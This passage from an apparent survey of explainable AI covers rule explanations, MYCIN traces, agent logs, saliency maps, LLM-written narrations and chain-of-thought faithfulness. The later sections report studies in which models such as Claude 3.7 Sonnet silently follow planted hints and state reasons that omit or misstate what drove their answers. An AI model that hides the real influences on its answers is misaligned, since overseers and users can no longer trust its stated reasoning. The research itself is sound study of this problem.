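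Lines and terms had statistically significant effects for only one of the two kinds of recommendation, but new concepts had a significant effect for both. A new concept is a combination of conditions that appears in several rules. For example, the customs office might define a parcel as "untraceable" if it has no return address or its sender paid in cash, and then use that word in its rules.

People answered about 13 seconds faster in the medicine experiment, and 8 seconds faster in the meal experiment, when the rules spelled out the combination each time instead of using a defined name for it. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help, and designers often try to shorten rules by defining terms. One possible reason for the result is that separate definitions make the rules harder to scan.

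None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and had set no tight deadline, so people could take longer over difficult rules. Someone with a queue of cases might make mistakes instead. People did give more wrong answers when they had to work out the effect of changing a fact than when they only had to work out a recommendation, and they took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer.

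Short explanations can also leave people dissatisfied. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions that mentioned one, two or three facts. About 35% thought one fact gave enough detail, compared with about 60% for three. People were also less likely to rate the one-fact explanations as understandable, although the study did not test whether they understood them.

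### Rules that stand in for a neural network

In the experiments on aliens, the rules were the whole system. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested the harder case where the rules only approximate a neural network. They trained one network to classify wines and another to classify mushrooms, each using six facts. Some people saw a decision tree with two or three levels of questions. Others saw a weight for each fact, which is a number to multiply the fact by before adding up the results. A third group saw a mixture of the two. The researchers chose cases so that every explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time.

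Each of the 340 participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

| Correct predictions | Tree on screen | Tree from memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% on screen |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | 72.3% from memory |

People found the tree much harder to remember than to read. With weights, having the explanation in view made no significant difference, perhaps because it is easier to remember that alcohol counts in a wine's favour than to remember an exact cut-off. Trees did better for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, and weights did better for wine when people worked from memory. Trees with three levels were not significantly harder than trees with two.

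Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have matched the network in only 90% of cases, so the tree's limited fidelity accounts for part of the shortfall in these scores. Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the participants were a select group.

In another 40 cases, people had to change one fact so that the network would give a different output. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights but only 26.8% with the tree. This is surprising because a tree shows exactly where its cut-offs are. People who had learned from the tree made smaller changes, probably because they were trying to recall those cut-offs. The network's output may also have changed at a slightly different point from the tree's. A tree can have high fidelity on ordinary cases and still be wrong close to its cut-offs, where someone looking for the smallest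 useful change will end up.

Clear rules may also persuade people to accept bad advice. In Cau and Spano's loan study, 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand. But according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies have found that rules often make people rely more on a model's predictions, even when they are wrong.

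### When source code helps

Source code is the most exact explanation of a short program written by hand. It includes every condition and cut-off, and a programmer can run it on any case. An experiment in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) suggests that other readers may get little from it. The researchers showed 231 people a simulated car on a motorway and asked them to make four predictions about what it would do next. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the car's rules, presented as a tree, a program of if-else statements, ordinary text or a tidied version of the text.

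People with the tree got about one more of the four predictions right than people with either kind of text. The program also improved predictions more than the tidied text did, on a score that accounted for confidence. Yet people rated the tidied text more useful than the tree or the program. People with little background in computer science did predict better with the tidied text than with the tree or the program, and one participant called the program "functionally useless".

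Even programmers can find code hard to understand. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) lists common reasons, such as length, poor documentation and unfamiliar software libraries, and notes that researchers have no effective measure of how understandable code is. This matters for systems that learn a program from data, because the learned program may be exact but hard to follow.

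Researchers can find out whether people can learn from such a program by testing them afterwards. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares people who study a problem unaided with people who also get a machine's explanation of what it has learned. Both groups then solve new cases without looking back at the material. Earlier studies had found a benefit from learned programs made of logical rules, and from explanations built from templates that experts had written. In the 2025 study, explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to examine.

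Source code explains much less when the model is a neural network. The customs office's network could run on three lines:

```
hidden  = relu(W1 @ parcel + b1)
score   = W2 @ hidden + b2
inspect = score > 0
```

The code multiplies the facts about a parcel by the numbers in `W1`, adds `b1` and replaces any negative results with zero. It then combines the results into a score using `W2` and `b2`. With different numbers, the same three lines could classify wines or mushrooms. The network learned its numbers for inspecting parcels in training, and none of them appear in the code. With six facts and 100 hidden units, there would be 801 of these numbers. BERT base, a language model from 2018, has 110 million, which would fill 220,000 pages at 500 numbers a page.

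An auditor should still read the code around the network. That code may contain a hand-written rule that sends every parcel from one country for inspection, whatever score the network gives it, and studying the network's weights would not reveal that rule.

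## Execution traces, animations and interactive displays

The execution trace of the lender's refusal fits on one line, but most systems take far more steps than readers want to see. A designer has to decide which steps to show, how to group them, and whether readers can ask for more.

### Asking WHY and HOW

MYCIN, the medical program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could settle the identity and then tried to establish each rule's conditions, asking the doctor for facts that no rule could supply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN stored each run as a "history tree". Every entry in the tree was a goal, with the questions MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried, including why any of them failed. Here is one branch:

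```
Goal: identify the organism
└─ Rule 3 needs the organism's category
   └─ Rule 37 needs to know whether the patient caught it in hospital
      └─ Question 15 to the doctor
```

The doctor could type WHY instead of answering question 15. MYCIN then displayed the goal one level up, finding the organism's category, with an English version of rule 37. The display separated the conditions MYCIN had already established, such as the organism's rod shape, from the one question 15 was about. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave "strongly suggestive evidence", or 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the next goal up, identifying the organism.

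HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked HOW about one established condition, that the organism could live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited rule 27, which had given evidence of 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that lives without oxygen. When the doctor asked HOW about the result of a laboratory stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the doctor's earlier answer.

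The doctor could follow one line of reasoning without reading the whole trace. The explanations were faithful to the rules because MYCIN generated the English from the same rules it ran. Programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 basic parts and written a template for each part, so a new rule needed no new explanatory text.

These commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project by its developers, an early command displayed the current rule in a programming language, and the team realised that an English version would help doctors. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program. This is evidence of what doctors wanted, but not of how well they understood the explanations they got. The developers also found that a simple question could mean four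 or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and had asked before.

### What a trace leaves out

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, objected that a trace can show what a program did but not why it was reasonable. Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials, medical staff and students asked questions such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing a dose. The program could list its steps, but it could not explain that the dose should be reduced because the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

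One of its traces concerned a patient with myxoedema, a thyroid condition. The program had added myxoedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and recorded myxoedema as a reason for the reduction. Most of these steps were bookkeeping. The trace did not plainly show that the program would lower the dose, or why a thyroid condition called for a lower one.

Rewriting the trace in better English would not have solved this, because the program did not contain the medical knowledge that the programmer had used to write it. The program could run without that knowledge, which Swartout compares to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

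Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the digitalis program itself and kept a record of how it did so. It started with a set of causal facts about the heart and some general principles of treatment. One principle was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN turned this into working code in four steps:

1. It took the goal of anticipating digitalis poisoning and found the principle that applied.
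2. It searched the causal facts for conditions that matched. High calcium and low potassium both did, because each can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm that digitalis can also cause.
3. It wrote code to check for each condition and reduce the dose if the patient had it.
4. It recorded which goal, principle and facts had produced each piece of code.

When a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, the old program's answer was that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN's answer was that high calcium has the same effect on the heart as digitalis, so the program would reduce the dose if calcium was high. XPLAIN also labelled the bookkeeping steps so that explanations for doctors could omit them.

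If one of the causal facts behind these justifications had been wrong, the explanation would still have been faithful to the program but factually incorrect. XPLAIN also needed principles from which to write the code. Nobody writes a neural network's weights from principles, so there are no comparable reasons to record.

### The complete trace of a neural network

It is easy to record everything a neural network does with one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". They point out that it formally proves the network gives this output for this input, but is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

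The customs office's network, for example, takes six facts about a parcel and has 100 hidden units. It multiplies each fact by a different number for each hidden unit, then multiplies each unit's result by another number, which makes 700 multiplications per parcel. Anyone could check a line such as 0.31 × 7 = 2.17, but checking all 700 would not tell them whether the parcel's weight mattered more than its sender.

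A useful explanation has to compress the trace, which can make it misleading. Suppose only one hidden unit responds to weight. It subtracts 5 from the weight in kilograms and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then doubles the result and adds it to the score. "Each extra kilogram adds 2 to the score" correctly summarises many lines of arithmetic for a 7 kg parcel, but it is wrong for a 3 kg parcel, because one more kilogram would leave the unit's result at zero. The full trace shows the arithmetic for only one parcel, but readers will naturally apply the summary to others.

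Like an extracted rule, a summary can match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish between matching a model's outputs and matching its internal steps, and they define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match those in the model. A complete trace meets this standard automatically, but researchers have to test whether a summary does.

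### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs or reading web pages. In many agents, a language model chooses each action. An agent's log typically lists the actions and their results, but not the computation inside the model.

Suppose a hotel asks an agent to repair its booking system, and entry 212 of a 400-entry log shows that the agent deleted a file. The hotel's engineer might have several questions, which need different kinds of information:

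| Question about entry 212 | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The command and its result |
| Which goal did the deletion serve? | A tree that groups actions under goals, as in MYCIN |
| What had the agent found out by then? | Links to earlier results in the log |
| Why was deleting the file reasonable? | Facts about the booking system, as XPLAIN used facts about the heart |
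| Why did the model choose this over another action? | Tests of the model itself |

Grouping an agent's log by goal would make it easier to read, but the groups would be less trustworthy than MYCIN's. MYCIN's goals were part of the program and determined which rules it tried. An agent's goals would usually have to come from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choices, or from someone else's summary of the log. Links to earlier results have a similar weakness, since they show what information the model had but not whether it used it.

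*SHRIMP* (2026) tested the effect of showing people a robot's planned steps. Participants gave the robot household tasks such as setting a table, and rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan as a series of basic actions than when they saw no plan. Nineteen participants said that seeing the actions helped them understand the plan, and some used them to work out how the robot had interpreted their instructions. These results concern perceived understanding, and being able to edit the plan may have raised the ratings. The plan was also much shorter than the logs of many software agents, which a reader may have to search for one bad decision.

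### A live display of a robot's plan

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports objective tests of a moving display. A small robot roamed a pen looking for people. It had six priorities, including avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery. A screen showed these priorities as a labelled diagram, and each lit up when it took control of the robot.

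In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre watched the robot itself, with the screen on or off. Afterwards, they described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which group they were in marked their answers for accuracy.

| | Without display | With display |
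|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, live robot | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, video | 68% | 74% (not significant) |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, live robot | 50% | 89% |

The display greatly improved accuracy in both experiments. In the video experiment, it did not make people significantly more likely to say they understood, so a survey that measured only perceived understanding would not have shown the benefit.

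Even with the display, people scored little more than half marks on average. Some thought the robot was making a 3D map, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate idea of the robot use clues from its surroundings to construct a plausible story.

The experiments do not show that movement caused the improvement. The display labelled the robot's priorities, and a label such as "Detect Human" reveals much of the robot's purpose. A printed list of the six priorities might have helped as well. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its decisions aloud and found an improvement similar to the one from the visual display, which also suggests that the information mattered more than the moving picture. In research on lessons, animation has only a modest average advantage over still pictures.

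### Game-playing agents

Researchers have also tested explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. These agents often play video games, where people can watch every move but cannot see how much reward the agent predicts it will bring.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple war game in which an agent had to choose one of four targets to attack. They divided 124 people with no AI training into four groups, all of which saw the game. One group also saw saliency maps of what influenced the agent, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. The reward bars showed how many points the agent expected from each kind of result, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

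At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. The two kinds of explanation seemed to help people notice different things. The agent predicted penalties for harming friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight people who noticed this had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps.

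The extra information did not reliably improve people's predictions of the agent's next move. They made 14 predictions, each before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation. On three of them, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these three, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A display can therefore help people describe an agent's general approach but still slow them down or mislead them about a particular choice.

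Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, compared choosing better clips with adding saliency maps as ways to explain longer runs. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different priorities, such as strongly avoiding ghosts. Some of the 133 participants saw clips from random moments, while others saw clips chosen by an algorithm. It picked moments when the agent's predicted results differed widely between actions, and it avoided clips that were too similar. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips.

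People who saw the selected clips were significantly better than those who saw random clips at identifying what mattered to each agent, and they were more satisfied with the explanations. When no saliency maps were shown, they were also better at choosing the stronger of two agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, although people who saw them with selected clips tended to write better descriptions. Most people did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the highlights were hard to follow in a moving video, and that people did not know what a highlight implied about the agent's later actions. An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found that saliency maps were no better than plain screenshots at helping people predict a Pac-Man agent's moves.

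These results suggest selecting the important steps in long agent logs before adding more detail to each step. However, a summary made of critical moments can give a false impression of how the agent usually behaves. Many language-model agents also don't estimate the reward from each action, so their designers would need another way to find the critical moments.

### Plausible stories about replays

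People watching a replay with moving highlights can easily invent an explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks behind it. The saliency map highlights the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel when the tunnel is moved sideways. But when they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlight changed in strength and pattern, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. The highlight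 seemed to depend heavily on the tunnel's location.

In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the score on the screen. When Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, or changed it at random, the agent played worse to varying degrees. The score therefore affected the agent, but the highlight stayed much the same each time, so the map could not show how much a change in the score would matter.

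The researchers also had the impression that enemies lit up more as they came closer to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer made no clear difference.

These tests covered one type of agent in two games, and an agent might have learned to use tunnels only where it usually makes them. The tests still show that the original explanations claimed more than the evidence supported. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by changing the game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have still used the maps on such agents mainly for exploratory analysis and have made few systematic measurements.

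### Letting people explore

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands let doctors choose which part of a run to see. Some newer displays also let people change the input and watch a new run after each change.

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested both kinds of interaction with 24 people. The participants saw explanations of how a model identified birds, in the form of heat-maps, scores for features such as wings, or matching regions from other images. Each form came in a static version and three interactive ones:

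- Filtering used a slider to hide or reveal parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Overlays named a part of the bird, or marked where it was, when people moved the pointer over the explanation.
- Counterfactuals let people change up to six features, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

People used filtering and overlays to find what they wanted without taking in everything at once. Half said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. With overlays, people found it easier to connect areas of the picture with parts of the bird, and they preferred overlays to the static version.

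Counterfactuals had larger benefits and larger drawbacks. Twenty participants found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level. Six used them to clear up a misunderstanding of a static explanation, for example by changing a colour and seeing which bar moved. But 12 found them overwhelming, and 11 struggled to separate the effects of different changes. Six features with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and people had about two minutes with each explanation. In 61 of 72 trials, they coped by changing one feature at a time and then changing it back.

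Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one change at a time, limiting the number of options, and starting with a static view that makes sense by itself. They also warn that people could keep changing the input until the explanation matches what they already believe.

The study is better evidence about how people use these controls than about how well they understand a model. Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. The explanations were also mock-ups, so the researchers could control what people saw but could not test whether exploring a real model would help people understand it accurately. A study could test this by letting people explore a working model and then asking them to predict its output for birds they had not seen.

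## Explanations in sentences

People who look at a chart or a heat-map have to put its meaning into words themselves. A natural-language explanation comes with the words already in place, so its value depends on where they came from. There are four main sources:

| Source | Procedure | What ties the text to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A program inserts attributions into sentences that a person wrote in advance | Fixed code copies each number and its direction |
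| Narration | A language model receives the attributions and writes prose about them | An instruction to follow the attributions |
| Stated reasons | The explained model, itself a language model, writes out its reasoning or justifies its answer | The same network produces the reasons and the answer, but they need not match |
| Description of activations | A language model puts numbers from inside a network into words | A test of whether the words are enough to predict or rebuild those numbers |

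### Filling a template

To fill a template, a program sorts the attributions by size, keeps the largest few and puts each one into a ready-made sentence:

```
{fact} {added | took off} {size} points.
```

For the refused loan applicant, this gives "Four missed payments added 12 points. Two years in the job took off 4 points." The program writes "added" for positive numbers and "took off" for negative ones, so the text cannot contradict the bar chart. However, if the attributions misrepresent the model, the text will too.

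Templates are repetitive and cannot connect two facts unless someone has written a sentence for that connection. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) compared templates with text that the language model GPT-3.5 wrote from the same attributions. The templates were faithful to the attributions by design but less helpful. People gave GPT-3.5's text the highest ratings, although it did not reproduce the numbers faithfully.

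### Turning the lender's bars into prose

A lender might prefer a more natural sentence, such as "We refused your application because you missed four payments." This is true, but it leaves out three things:

- The sizes: missed payments counted three times as much as time in the job, 12 points against 4.
- The factor that counted the other way: two years in the job lowered the score.
- The threshold: the writer has to get this from the source line, because the bars leave it out too.

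A language model might write a more fluent explanation: "Your four missed payments suggest that you are struggling with money, and your short time in the job adds to the risk." This version has two errors. Time in the job counted in the applicant's favour, and the lender's model has no information about whether anyone is struggling with money.

A writer can catch such errors with five checks:

1. Values: does each fact match the record? (Four payments and two years do.)
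2. Signs: does each fact push the decision in the direction the text claims?
3. Order: does the most important fact come first?
4. Added causes: can the writer trace every reason in the text to an attribution?
5. Omissions: does the text leave out a large factor that pushed the other way?

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates the checks of values, signs and order. One language model writes the narration, and another extracts the value, sign and rank of each fact from it. Ordinary code then compares these with the original attributions, and the first model rewrites the text to correct any mismatch. In the best setup, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narrations by 90%. These checks would not catch an invented reason such as "struggling with money", so the writer still has to look for those. The method also assumes that the attributions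 are faithful to the model being explained.

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such errors occur. They took the records of 400 people for whom a model had predicted a bad outcome, such as failing to repay a loan. Five language models then explained each prediction from its three largest attributions. The attributions came from SHAP, a widely used method that averages a fact's contribution over all combinations of the other facts.

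| Language model | Correct values | Correct signs | Correct ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Most sign errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable facts, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past".

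These errors can affect some groups more than others. In data on employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, got text that correctly stated whether the most important fact counted for or against them. Hiding the employee's gender from the language model would not solve this, because the errors came from the figure for experience.

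Attributions give a number for each fact but don't explain why it matters. A writer who wants a story with causes and effects has to find the reasons elsewhere and may invent them. A language model can easily supply common reasons that have nothing to do with the model being explained.

### When a model explains itself

A language model can also explain its own answers, either by writing out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards. Unlike a later justification, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model processes that text when it answers. But the chain of thought may leave out other influences on the answer.

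*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's activations found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. That method is correct, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done.

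Researchers cannot trace the activations behind every answer, so many use a simpler test with hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

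If the model switches its answer 100 times and acknowledges the hint in 25 of them, it scores 25%. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints on questions the model had answered correctly, which makes it less likely that a switch is the model's own mistake.

In an early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer in the examples always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

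Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not apply to reasoning models in general.

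A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of an influence on the answer in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer may therefore miss an influence mentioned in the chain of thought. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

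A planted hint is also easier to notice than many real influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in a tool's output, such as emails an AI agent had looked up. Some summarised the preference, while others were raw material from which the model had to infer it.

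The researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to adapt the answer to the preference. All 15 models did this less often when the clue came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also did it less often when they had to infer the preference. Asking the models to state how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in silent use of the clues for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed more of the clues in the user's message.

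### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. No short text can list everything that influenced a neural network, so a chain of thought may omit the hint but still describe reasoning that mattered.

To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. The reasoning had therefore affected the answer in those cases, even though it never mentioned the hint.

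The models also answered the same questions repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had nearly a 90% chance of acknowledging a professor's hint at least once. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or when black squares marked the suggested answer. Leaving out the professor's hint fits the idea of an incomplete explanation, but the models seem to rarely report the other two influences at all.

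The objection limits what the hint test can prove, but it does little to help a reader who needs the missing cause, because a refused applicant, for example, receives only one explanation, not 16. Chains of thought may be more reliable on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not get the answer without it.

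### Do stated reasons predict what a model will do?

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other language models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

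```
(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 30% of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also led to better predictions than explanations by other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answers. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

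Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Its stated principle did not explain why it had spared the women both times.

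People may benefit less than these predictors did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question.

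### Putting activations into words

Some researchers look inside the network instead of asking the model for its reasons. To describe a single unit, they give a language model passages in which the unit was highly active and ask what those passages have in common. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits Bills and colleagues (2023) with a way of scoring the description. Another language model uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on each word of a new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

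Suppose the description is "names of diseases":

| | The | clinic | treated | her | measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), even though the description does not explain the response to "clinic". The unit may respond to medical topics in general. Another method, detection, takes less computation but tests only predictions of which passages activate the unit, so it can miss the same problem if every passage about medicine names a disease.

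Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the score cannot distinguish what a unit responds to from something that tends to occur with it. Predicting when a unit is active also does not show how the unit affects the model's output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore adds a test in which researchers amplify the unit and check whether a language model can use the description to recognise the resulting text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a scoring model trained with the description left blank as a control. If this model does nearly as well as one given the description, a high score is poor evidence that the description is good.

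The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of features, the patterns of activation that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network. On three of the four measures they tested, when they drew a new random sample of text, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten no more than chance would predict. A single high score is therefore weak evidence that one description is better than another.

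Natural language autoencoders describe a whole set of activations at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training improves both copies together by rewarding a close match between the original and rebuilt activations (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

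*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a description can identify activations without being true of them. A shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test in which descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev, who ran the test, took this mainly as a sign that rebuilding activations from the descriptions worked, not that the descriptions were good.

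The wording of an explanation also depends on how training starts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes starting from deliberately implausible guesses, such as a description of dogs when the text is a baking recipe. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model rated 0.7% of this kind of autoencoder's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% of the original's.

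Changing the activations provides better evidence. In one case that Šekrst and Geld discuss, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from it and used the difference to alter the model's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Anthropic looks for themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and checks its findings by other methods.

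### Why sentences persuade

A sentence can name a cause, which a bar chart cannot. It can also sound certain and fill gaps with common knowledge, so readers may not notice which parts came from the model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found that adding text to charts and heat-maps raised both perceived understanding and trust, but did not test comprehension objectively.

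Even an empty reason can persuade people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first with five pages. About 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. But with 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, perhaps because people think harder about a larger favour.

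Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations of an AI system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a program that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. They reported similar levels of trust with the empty explanations and the real ones. The study was small and measured only reported trust, so it does not show that people would follow bad advice. Still, its result is a reason for studies of explanations to include an empty one for comparison, since a rise in trust might come simply from the presence of some text.

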